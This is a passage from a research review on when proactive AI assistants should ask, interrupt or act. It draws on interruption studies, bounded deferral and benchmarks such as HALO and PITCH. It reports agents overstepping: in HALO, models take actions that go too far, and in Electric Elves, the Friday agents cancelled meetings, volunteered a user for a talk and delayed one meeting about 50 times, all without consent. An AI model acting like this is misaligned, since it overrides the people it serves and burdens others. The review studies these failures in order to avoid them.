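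Newer methods don't remove this difficulty. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold, but they chose the rewards (1 for identifying an animal, 10 for a correct diagnosis) and the penalty for each question. The harm done by a mistake also changes while a person works. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat that harm as fixed, but concede that a miss does more harm as a deadline approaches and that a false alarm does less once someone is visibly stuck.

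In some tasks, a computer can calculate how useful a question is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark called Ask2Decide, in which an agent has to make a plan but only a human operator knows some of the facts. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could be without each fact. The benchmark also includes facts that wouldn't change the plan, to identify agents that ask about everything. This method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what makes a good question, but it only works when a computer can score the plan, and it doesn't measure how much an interruption bothers the operator.

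### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The method also needs p to be calibrated, which means that when an agent puts p at 0.8, the user has the goal about 80% of the time. LookOut's estimates could be too high because half of its training messages were relevant to scheduling, while in a real inbox the share might be one in ten. When a classifier is trained on an even mix, a score of 0.80 means that the text is four times as typical of scheduling messages as of others. If only one message in ten is relevant, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and this evidence raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. An assistant that used the raw score would be close to sending an invitation when it had barely enough evidence to ask a question. Horvitz doesn't mention a correction for this, though retraining on the user's own email would have reduced the error.

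Fu and colleagues tested what happens when a careful decision rule gets unreliable probabilities. Their agent estimates how likely it is that the user needs help, and separately how likely they are to accept it, much as Lumière separated a user's problem from the chance that help was welcome. It intervenes if the chance of acceptance reaches

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + chance of need × cost of a miss)

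Suppose unwanted help is as bad as a failure to help when needed. If the user is 90% likely to need help, the agent should step in only when the user is at least 53% likely to accept it. If the user is only 20% likely to need help, that threshold rises to 83%.

The test used 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday computer use. Before training for the task, a small language model did worse with this formula than with a fixed threshold of 0.5. With the formula, it caught 72% of the moments when help was wanted, and 32% of its offers were unwanted. With the fixed threshold, it caught 92%, and 28% of its offers were unwanted. After training, it caught 99% with the formula, and 25% of its offers were unwanted. Calibration reduced the share of unwanted offers to 23%. Three language models judged which offers were welcome, and in a sample of events they agreed with the consensus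 of human volunteers 89% of the time.

The formula depends on accurate probabilities, so a team that can't check its agent's probabilities against what users wanted should probably start with a simple threshold and choose it by trial.

### How well models detect a need for help

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test so far. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of volunteers' ordinary computer use, with a screenshot every second, and divided it into 28,528 events. About a quarter of these involved a language model, which the researchers treated as evidence that the person wanted help. They gave a model the five minutes of activity before each event and tested whether it could identify the events in which people sought help. They chose the other events to resemble these, so that the model couldn't score well just by recognising an idle computer.

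Without special training, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. It caught 81% of the moments when people wanted help, but 39% of its offers would have been false alarms. GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of those moments by offering help almost every time, and it was right 55% of the time overall.

The F1 scores in this test look better than they are. F1 combines the share of needs that an agent catches with the share of its offers that are right. The published results imply that people wanted help at about half of the test moments, so an agent that always offered help would score about 67%. The best untrained models scored only slightly higher, at about 71%.

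In real work people want help much less than half the time. DeepSeek-V3.2's results imply that it would have offered help at about 52% of the moments when nobody wanted it. If users want help at one moment in ten, a "yes" from this model raises the probability that they want it from 10% to only about 15%. In the email example, that is too low to justify even asking a question. The model would do better over a whole working day, because many moments would be easier than those in the test, but the calculation shows why a high catch rate alone isn't enough to judge a model by.

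Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 741 examples of real behaviour, and its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62.1%. One reason may be that real people ask for help in bursts, with long gaps between them. When the researchers had a language model decide when a user would ask, the requests were much more evenly spread.

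Most of the volunteers were students, who may not work like other people. The test also treats turning to a chatbot as a sign that the person would have welcomed an unrequested offer of help. But someone who already knows what to ask, and is about to ask it, may not want an assistant to offer help first.

### Whether the decision needs a language model

An assistant that watches someone work has to decide hundreds of times an hour whether to speak, and it should nearly always stay silent. Running a large language model for every decision is slow and expensive. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, tried a much smaller graph model. It links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved, so three edits of the same script are connected even if other work came between them. The graph model estimates the probability that the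 current event warrants help, and ranks the files and pages the help should be about. A language model writes a suggestion only if the probability is at least 0.5.

The researchers first measured how often a trigger gives a higher score to an event that needs help than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The graph model scored 0.738, and the best language model in this comparison scored 0.668. The graph model took 11 milliseconds per event, while the fastest language model took 40. But none of these language models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a small graph model ranks events better than the strongest language models do.

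Liu and colleagues also combined the graph model with 14 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. F1 rose for all of them, by an average of 16.7 points. Better decisions about when to speak explain only a small part of that gain, and knowing what the user was working on evidently mattered more. When the researchers kept the list of relevant files but ran the language model at every event, average F1 fell by just 3.2 points. Replacing the list with unrelated items lowered it by 8.6 points.

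So an assistant doesn't seem to need a language model to decide when to speak. The stronger argument for leaving it out is the computation it saves, since the graph model can check each event in 14 milliseconds on a laptop and the accuracy gain is modest.

However, the graph model's scores are poor probabilities. On average they differed from the true frequencies by 34 percentage points, and by 23 after a standard correction. The training data probably contributed, because 88% of the training events were labeled as appropriate for help, while a judge found that help was needed in only about a third of the test events. The correction lowers a raw score of 80% to about 60%, which is enough to change the agent's choice in the email example from sending the invitation to asking first. Designers can set a single threshold by trial if the scores rank events well, but choosing between three options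 by expected utility requires accurate probabilities.

### Too early and too much

Newer models still tend to intervene when they shouldn't. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 situations set among the emails, calendars, messages and files of 50 fictional people. At each point a model could observe, draw the person's attention to something, prepare something such as a draft, or take an action that affected others or changed the person's commitments. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses. The table shows five of the models. A single response can be both too early and too much.

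| Model | Took no action | Wrongly took no action | Too early | Too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |

Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. The two best models held back far more often than the others in the table. As a result, they missed more chances to help, but avoiding bad interventions more than made up for this. At 623 moments that both Gemini models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it gained 6 points from acceptable interventions but lost 21 points from correct silences.

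In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz suggested that an uncertain assistant could gather more information as well as ask a question. The models that Pei and colleagues tested could search the person's files and records, and the models that searched more usually did better. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders from models that had read a relevant file or record, compared with 41% from models that had read none. Part of this gap arose because better models searched more, but a gap of about 9 percentage points remained when the researchers compared reminders at the same points and allowed for differences between models. Looking something up doesn't take the user's attention, so an agent with permission to read the files should usually try that before asking.

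Annotators rejected some responses even when they were well timed. Among these, 53% of the reminders gave too little help, while 76% of the completed actions did too much. For three-quarters of those excessive actions, another model had produced an acceptable reminder or draft at the same point, which supports the principle of doing less.

The annotators who gave these verdicts had similar backgrounds, and the agent had not interrupted their own work. Each test also stops after one response, so it doesn't measure how people react to repeated offers over a week. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked participants in real group chats when they would have welcomed a message. Models that had to decide as the chat unfolded often spoke too early and almost never considered waiting.

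## Choosing the moment to interrupt

An agent with a useful message still has to choose when to deliver it. Delaying the message by a minute or two can make it much less disruptive. How long to wait depends on how much the interruption would disrupt the user and how quickly the message loses its value.

### What an interruption costs

Researchers time how long people take to finish or resume a task, count their errors, and ask them to rate their stress and effort. These measures can give conflicting results.

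Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German students, to play a human-resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with questions. These were about staffing in one set and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The times below exclude time spent answering the supervisor.

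| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People finished the emails about 10% faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, and they made no more errors. But they wrote slightly less and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people expect to lose time to interruptions and speed up to compensate. Questions related to the task had about the same harmful effects as unrelated ones.

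A company that tracked only speed and errors would see nothing wrong with these interruptions. But each set of emails took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up that pace all day.

Other experiments found a different pattern. The working paper *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports longer task times and no effect on stress. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites an experiment by Bailey and Konstan in which interruptions in the middle of a task made people take up to 27% longer, with up to twice the errors and twice the anxiety. The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Answering a dozen short emails requires remembering little from one to the next, and *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) cites work by Speier and colleagues in which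 interruptions improved performance in some settings but reduced it on complex tasks.

Sometimes people never return to a task after an interruption. McFarlane recounts how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's checklist at Detroit with new taxiing instructions. The crew did not go back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

Office alerts rarely do that much harm, but they can seriously distract people from their work. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. They counted a switch to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert as a response to it. By that measure, employees responded at once to 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts.

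Employees who responded immediately to an email alert spent an average of nine or ten minutes on the email and whatever else caught their attention. Once they began returning to their earlier work, they took an average of about 17 minutes to resume it. For instant messages, the averages were 8 minutes away from the work and 11 minutes to resume it.

The standard deviations were larger than the averages, which suggests that some very long absences pulled the averages up. The study also had no comparison period without alerts, and everyone the researchers interviewed said they checked email out of habit anyway, so some of those absences would have happened without an alert.

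In the logs, people returned sooner to windows that were more than three-quarters visible than to windows that were mostly covered. An assistant that opens beside the user's work, rather than on top of it, may therefore make it easier to return to that work.

Turning alerts off doesn't help everyone. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found in *Notifications and Awareness* that without email alerts, some people checked their email less often, but others checked it more.

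### Four ways to deliver an interruption

McFarlane compared four methods of interrupting people using a video game. Thirty-six players steered stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy, and each diplomat needed three well-timed bounces to reach safety. The computer interrupted players with a small puzzle about matching colours or shapes 80 times in each round of four and a half minutes. Each puzzle hid the game while the diplomats continued to fall.

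With immediate delivery, each puzzle covered the game as soon as it arose. With negotiated delivery, the screen flashed briefly and the player decided when to open the puzzle. With mediated delivery, software held the puzzles back until there were few diplomats on the screen, while preventing a long queue. With scheduled delivery, puzzles appeared every 25 seconds.

| Measure | Best method | Worst method |
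|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Puzzles completed | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Promptness on the puzzles | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

In an example McFarlane gives, one player saved 80 of 118 diplomats over two rounds without puzzles. The same player saved 65 with negotiated delivery, 46 each with immediate and mediated delivery, and 39 with scheduled delivery.

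Mediation also did poorly on this measure across the whole group, with no statistically significant increase in diplomats saved over immediate delivery. The mediator was weak because it used a single clue and gave no sign that a puzzle was waiting. Players who chose their own moment could prepare for the interruption. McFarlane noticed that some moved the stretcher-bearers to where the next diplomat would land, solved one puzzle, and came back just in time.

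The drawback of negotiation is that people put interruptions off. McFarlane recommends it as the best general method, but prefers immediate delivery where small differences in promptness matter. For example, an email assistant that has found a possible meeting can show a small mark on its icon and let the user choose when to respond, but a collision warning in a cockpit needs to interrupt the pilot immediately.

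### Breakpoints

To time interruptions well, a mediator needs a better signal than how busy the screen looks. Iqbal and Bailey use breakpoints, the boundaries between parts of a task. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people watched videos of someone folding clothes or washing dishes and largely agreed on where each step ended.

Iqbal and Bailey distinguish fine, medium and coarse breakpoints in a person's work. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint might be switching from editing code to running it, a medium one moving to another file in the same project, and a coarse one switching from programming to a media player. Mental effort drops briefly at these moments, which may be why interruptions then do less harm. In their earlier experiments, people resumed work faster and felt less frustrated when messages arrived at breakpoints, and coarser breakpoints helped more. However,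 the researchers had located the breakpoints beforehand and sent each message by hand.

Oasis automatically detects breakpoints in a user's work. It keeps a 30-second history of events such as mouse movements, key presses and window changes, and every few seconds it uses statistical models to estimate whether the user has just reached a breakpoint. The models were trained on recordings of people at work, in which observers had marked the breakpoints. Oasis can detect coarse breakpoints in any program, but it needs a plug-in to detect smaller ones.

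A program sending a message through Oasis specifies which kind of breakpoint to wait for and the maximum wait. A reminder about a talk can wait for a coarse breakpoint, while a message about an error in the code on the screen should wait only for a fine one.

Oasis can also look for the coarsest breakpoint within the time limit. If the user reaches a medium breakpoint with 50 seconds left, Oasis checks how often, in past data, a coarse breakpoint followed a medium one within 50 seconds. If that happened in 70 of 100 cases, waiting is probably worthwhile. If it happened in only 20, Oasis should send the message now.

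In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) report that their models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing the three sizes of breakpoint. Delivering messages at breakpoints still reduced frustration, and people reacted to them faster. A designer might start with the simplest policy, waiting for the next breakpoint of any size, because it doesn't require the models to tell the sizes apart.

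### Bounded deferral

A breakpoint may not come soon enough. Bounded deferral deals with this by holding a message until the user is free, but never beyond a set time. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) describe it as a commitment by a device to relay each message before that message's own deadline, while looking for a good moment in the meantime. The procedure has four steps:

1. When a message arrives, check whether the user is free, and deliver it at once if so.
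2. If the user is busy, estimate how the loss from delay will grow, and set a bound.
3. Keep checking, and deliver the message at the first free moment.
4. If the bound arrives first, deliver the message anyway.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out where to put the bound. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the loss from a delay of t minutes, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy after t minutes. The expected cost of setting the bound at t is

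W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + the expected loss from delay if the user becomes free before t

The first term covers users who are still busy when the delay reaches its bound, so they are both delayed and interrupted. The second covers users who become free earlier and are only delayed.

In the simplest case, a busy user is equally likely to become free at any moment, at a rate of λ per minute. The agent should then keep waiting as long as

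rate at which the loss is growing < λ × c

The right-hand side is the agent's expected saving per minute from waiting for the user to become free. If the loss grows at an increasing rate, the best bound is the time when the two sides are equal.

Suppose an interruption does 6 points of harm and busy users become free at a rate of 0.5 per minute, so the average wait is two minutes. Waiting then saves 3 points per minute. Two messages arrive while the user is writing a report. A client asks to move this afternoon's call to 15 minutes from now, and a colleague has commented on a draft due this evening. The loss from a delay of t minutes is 0.5t² points for the client's message and 0.15t² for the colleague's comments, so it grows at t and 0.3t points per minute, respectively.

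| | Client's call | Comments on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Best bound | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance that the user is still busy then | 22% | 0.7% |
| Expected cost of delivering at once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Expected cost with the bound | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Expected cost of waiting however long it takes | 4.0 | 1.2 |

If the user pauses after two minutes, the assistant delivers both messages, starting with the client's. If the user is still writing after three minutes, the assistant interrupts with the client's message. Since it has already interrupted, it could add a line about the comments, as long as this doesn't distract from the call.

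Waiting is much better than immediate delivery for both messages, but the bound on the wait matters only for the call, because nearly everyone will be free before the comments reach their bound.

Some losses stop growing after a certain point. If a discount ends at five o'clock, delay matters a great deal just before five and hardly at all afterward. The agent then has to choose between a maximum wait that ends shortly before five and no maximum, which may be better if the discount is small. Although the calculation doesn't always produce a maximum wait, a designer may want one anyway, because users can rely on a system more easily if they know that nothing will wait longer than, say, an hour.

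The constant rate is also a simplification. Someone in a one-hour meeting is unlikely to become free after two minutes, and an assistant that can read the calendar should take that into account.

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on the program they were using and whether a microphone picked up conversation. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within two minutes.

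Horvitz and colleagues treat these durations as an upper limit on how long a message would wait, because it could arrive partway through a spell. No message would wait longer than the spell it arrives in, but messages are more likely to arrive during long spells than short ones. With the published standard deviation of 52 seconds, a message that arrives at a random moment in a busy spell would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is longer than the average spell. That is still under a minute, so their case for deferral holds. A more serious worry is that a rule may count people as free whenever they switch programs, even if they are still concentrating on the same problem.

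Over one week, a four-minute limit would have cut the number of email alerts that arrived during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for another. These figures were calculated from logs, so they don't show whether either employee would have felt less disrupted.

### Timing help from language models

A suggestion from a language model may take a minute to understand, much longer than the second it takes to read an email alert. Researchers have often tested such suggestions in programming, because an editor gives the assistant a detailed record of what the person is doing.

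*Need Help?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a chat assistant that offered programmers unprompted suggestions. The programmers benefited overall, but the results depended on the assistant's design. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu and colleagues had 18 people try three versions of a programming assistant. One only answered prompts, one also took the initiative, and one took the initiative while showing where in the code it was working and what it was doing. People worked more efficiently when the assistant took the initiative, but they were also disrupted. Showing the assistant's activity reduced the disruption.

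A later field study suggests that breakpoints matter here too. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant in their usual editor offered to improve their code. They engaged with 52% of suggestions made at boundaries in their work, such as just after committing a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, such as after declining an edit. Timing may not explain the whole difference, since someone who has just declined one suggestion may not want another, whenever it comes.

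Assistants can also look for signs of difficulty in the person rather than in the work. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, gave 32 people a survey with factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works. Sensors measured the electrical activity of their skin, which changes with arousal, and software tracked their mouse movements. When a classifier fitted to each person predicted that they needed help, a language model offered to explain parts of the question.

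Each person tried three versions. One adjusted its timing toward the person's signs of overload, one in the opposite direction, and one at random. With well-timed help, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of moments when people needed help but didn't get it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. People also rated that version more efficient, dependable and benevolent.

The study is good evidence that help should come when people are struggling. It is weaker evidence about exactly when to interrupt, because much of the benefit may come from offering help on the right questions. Offering help unprompted matters in surveys because people seldom ask for it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than 10% of respondents often used optional explanations. Few people outside a laboratory will want to wear a skin sensor to fill in a form.

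### When to speak in a group chat

Group conversations are harder, because a message can be relevant at many points and it interrupts everyone at once. Wang and colleagues built the PITCH benchmark to isolate timing. They recruited 89 people, many from universities, who chatted in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes. Some groups discussed a research question and others planned a trip or an event. Afterward, the participants wrote messages that an assistant could usefully have sent, such as the price of a bus ticket. Group members then marked the best point for each message and the range of points they would have accepted, or said that it should not appear at all. They made 1,091 judgements about 384 messages.

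The researchers gave 15 models the same messages and asked them to choose when to send each one. In the live test, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and had to answer yes or no after each turn, and a yes was final. The table gives averages across all models and settings, and the results of 56 people recruited online who took the live test.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best point | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
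|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, with the next five turns visible | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, with the whole chat visible | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

In the live test, 46.4% of the models' choices came before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0% came after every range had ended. People from outside the group also found it hard, choosing too early 39.7% of the time. They did better than the average model but did not beat the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which matched someone's best point 32.8% of the time.

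Timing is hard partly because an agent that reconsiders a message after every turn has many chances to send it too soon. If it wrongly decides to send the message 3% of the time, it has a 53% chance of sending it within the first 25 turns, about halfway through a typical chat in this benchmark. An error rate that would look excellent in a test of single moments can therefore still cause early interruptions in many conversations.

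The models' reasoning suggests another cause. In nearly 93% of their justifications for speaking, they cited the message's fit with the current topic, while in 0.14% they considered waiting. Seeing the next five turns barely improved their choices, so not knowing the next few remarks was probably not the main difficulty. A designer could ask the model whether a better moment is likely to come and whether the message would still be useful then. Wang and colleagues didn't test different instructions, so how much that would help is unknown.

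In written chat, an assistant can also correct for lateness. It can wait until the subject is clear and then attach its message to an earlier remark, as people do when they reply in a thread.

The participants judged the timing after they knew how the conversation had turned out. Their answers show when they would have liked a message, but not whether sending it would have improved the discussion. A real message might also have changed what people said next. The participants judged each message on its own rather than as part of a series.

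### People disagree about the right moment

Even people in the same conversation often chose different moments to interrupt. They all agreed on the best point for only 30% of the messages in PITCH. For half the messages, the earliest and latest choices were no more than two turns apart, but for a tenth, the gap was 19 turns or more. When people reconsidered after seeing everyone else's choices, they kept their original best point 85% of the time.

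Many of these disagreements were reasonable. A suggestion about snacks could have come when the group first mentioned food, or much later when they came back to it. People tended to agree when a message answered a direct question, such as what a bus fare would cost.

People also disagree about how interruptions should be delivered. In McFarlane's experiment, 17 players liked negotiated delivery best, but 7 preferred mediated, 6 immediate and 5 scheduled delivery, and 5 players ranked negotiated delivery last. Any single default would have gone against the preference of about half the players or more.

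The length of busy spells also varies from person to person. In a small study that Horvitz and colleagues describe, a program manager's busy spells lasted 21 seconds on average, while a software developer's lasted 202. An agent that waited at most one minute for a free moment would usually find one with the manager, but would often interrupt the developer while they were still busy.

Asking people about themselves is a poor way to choose their interruption settings. McFarlane's players rated their own skills and experience with interruptions before playing, but their ratings didn't predict their performance. Mark and colleagues found that two personality traits predicted how fast people finished interrupted work, but explained only 14% of the variation. The preferences of players who had tried all four of McFarlane's methods were a better guide, since these players tended to play the main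 game best with the method they preferred. An assistant could therefore let new users try two or three arrangements for a few days each before they choose. Until then, a quiet sign that a message is waiting is a sensible default for anything that isn't urgent.

Personal settings can't fully solve the problem in a group, because everyone receives the message at the same time. In PITCH, 77% of the messages had at least one moment that everyone who placed the message would have accepted, although this shared range was usually only about three turns long. An assistant should aim for that range rather than for any one person's ideal moment. For the other 23%, no moment suited everyone, and a private message to the person who needs the information may be better than a public one.

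## What to do when nobody answers before the deadline

An assistant that has held a message until the deadline can simply deliver it. A question is harder, because the user may not answer even if the assistant asks in good time. Horvitz's LookOut treated an ignored offer of help as a refusal and disappeared. That did little harm, since the user could still open the calendar by hand and nobody else was waiting. When other people are waiting, losses build up until the decision is made.

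### Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave its members software assistants that ran day and night. The group called the project Electric Elves and each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe the project in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011; first published in 2002). Friday could tell colleagues that its user was running late, reschedule a meeting, volunteer the user for a research talk, and order lunch. It contacted the user through a workstation window, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone.

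Friday most often had to decide whether the user would get to a meeting on time. Users could usually answer this more accurately than Friday could, but their colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply.

The first version learned from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked what the user wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, which are branching sets of simple tests. One chose an action and the other determined whether to ask first. Early trials went well, but Friday waited indefinitely for a reply when the second tree led it to ask, so colleagues turned up, heard nothing and wasted their time.

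The researchers added a time-out, so Friday acted by itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This helped, but the system failed badly once it ran around the clock. Researcher Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. Another researcher's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. One user's Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

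The time-out only partly explains these mistakes. It caused the wrong choice about the weekly meeting and triggered the unwanted offer to speak, although the offer also came from a rule Friday had learned from too few examples. Poor learning alone explains the cancelled meeting with the director. The 50 delays came from a learned rule that Friday applied correctly, but that didn't factor in the nuisance to everyone else.

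A single time limit also worked poorly for people who moved around. On average, users took five minutes to answer a question on their workstation and an hour on their handheld. If an answer is equally likely to come at any moment, a five-minute time limit expires before 37% of workstation answers and 92% of handheld answers arrive.

### How long to wait before acting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. A transfer of control hands a decision from machine to person or back, and a strategy is a planned sequence of such transfers, which can also include steps that move the deadline. One of the simplest is to ask the person, wait T minutes, and then act. Its expected utility is

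∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (H − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (A − W(T))

H is the quality of the person's decision, and A is the quality of the agent's. Quality depends on how likely the decision is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. W(t) is the loss from waiting t minutes, p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T. The integral covers the cases where the person answers in time, and the last term covers the cases where the agent has to act.

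To find the best T, consider waiting slightly longer. If people who haven't yet answered do so at a rate of r per minute, then p(T) = r × S(T), and the derivative of the expected utility is

S(T) × [r × (H − A) − W′(T)]

The first term in the brackets is the expected gain per minute from getting the person's decision instead of the agent's. The second is the rate at which the waiting cost is growing. The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as

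W′(T) < r × (H − A)

and act when the two sides become equal. The rule for holding back a message had the same form, with the cost of interrupting in place of the gap in quality.

In an invented example, the person's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's 6, the person answers at a rate of 0.1 per minute, and waiting t minutes loses 0.02t² points. The loss grows by 0.04t points per minute, while the expected gain from waiting is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points per minute. The two rates are equal at 10 minutes.

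Asking and waiting up to 10 minutes is worth about 7.5 points. Acting at once is worth 6. Waiting forever is also worth 6, because the average delay cancels out the benefit of a better decision. The exact limit isn't critical here, since 5 minutes scores 7.2 and 15 minutes scores 7.3.

### When a time-out is unsafe

For example, an agent that is right nine times in ten has a quality of 6 if a right decision gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 30. If a wrong decision loses 190 points instead, the agent's quality is −10 with the same error rate. The table shows the effect of changing the response rate or the harm from a wrong decision.

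| Situation | Best wait | Value with best wait | Value with a 5-minute limit | Value of waiting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 min | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Person answers in 5 min on average | 20 min | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Person answers in 60 min on average | 1.7 min | 6.1 | 5.8 | −134 |
| Wrong decision costs 190 | 50 min | 6.0 | −2.5 | 6.0 |
| Wrong decision costs 190, and person answers in 60 min on average | 8.3 min | −8.7 | −8.9 | −134 |

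The agent should wait less time when users answer slowly, because it gains less from each extra minute, and more time when its mistakes would do more harm. In the fourth row, a five-minute limit is much worse than no limit, and the agent loses almost nothing by never acting. Friday was in roughly this position whenever its time-out left it to decide whether to cancel an important meeting. Scerri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model, in which a fixed five-minute limit works well when the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's.

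In the last row, no time limit gives a good result, and switching to a harmless fallback helps far more than adjusting the timer. Instead of guessing whether to cancel, Friday could tell the others that it has not heard from its user and that they should start without the user. If that message is worth a dependable 4 points, asking and then falling back on it after two and a half minutes is worth 4.1 instead of −8.7.

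Some questions should have no time-out. If waiting does the same harm every minute, and an answer is equally likely at any moment, neither side of the stopping rule changes as time passes, so an agent that was right to start waiting is still right to wait an hour later. With the original qualities and response rate, a steady loss of 0.3 points per minute makes waiting forever worth 7 points, compared with 6 for acting at once. At 0.5 per minute, waiting forever is worth 5, and the agent shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues derive a general version of this result. A time-out makes sense when each minute of waiting does more harm than the last, as when a room full of people is waiting, or when an answer becomes less likely over time.

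Answers often become less likely as time passes, because silence is a sign that the person is away. Suppose a user is equally likely to be at their desk, where they answer in five minutes on average, or out with a handheld, when they take an hour on average. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that they are at their desk has fallen from 50% to 14%. With the original qualities and waiting cost, the agent should stop waiting after about six minutes. If it knew where the user was, it would wait 20 minutes for someone at their desk and less than two for someone who was out. Some users carried a GPS device with their handheld, which gave Friday some of this information.

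### Moving the deadline

Friday could also gain time for an answer by telling the other Fridays that the meeting would start later. In the worked example, suppose ten minutes have passed without an answer, and the assistant can postpone the meeting by ten minutes so that the penalty for waiting starts growing from zero again. Asking and waiting for up to ten more minutes is then worth 7.5, compared with 6 for acting now, so the postponement is worthwhile if its harm to the other people is less than about 1.5 points.

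That also explains why 50 short delays were a mistake. Each one might have passed such a test on its own, but each postponement of the same meeting annoys people more than the last. If the first loses 0.5 points, the second 1 and the third 2, Friday should postpone twice at most. Scerri and colleagues' new version made a fourth delay effectively impossible. It also planned ahead, so it could calculate that one long delay was better than a series of short ones.

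Gaining more time for an answer helps most when the chance of getting one is moderate, because someone who almost never answers won't use the extra time and someone who answers quickly doesn't need it. The extra time matters less when the harm from waiting grows slowly.

Friday needed to choose among many such sequences, and the user might change location in the middle of one. The researchers therefore modeled each meeting as a Markov decision process, with about 2,800 possible situations that differed in factors such as the time left, the user's location, and whether the user had replied. For each situation, a program calculated the action with the highest expected utility, taking into account what might happen next. In one of the resulting plans, Friday asks the user, waits when no answer comes, and later delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

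The estimates behind these plans depended heavily on where the user was. For a small meeting with the user in their office, acting at once scored 14.8, while asking and then acting scored 41.9. For a large meeting where the user had only a passive part and was away from the department, both scored 14.6, so asking added nothing. Adding a delay lowered the score to 7.7, presumably because postponing a large meeting inconveniences many people and the user was unlikely to reply anyway. Waiting forever scored about −2 × 10¹⁷, but that figure results from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially and is not a realistic estimate of the harm a late meeting does.

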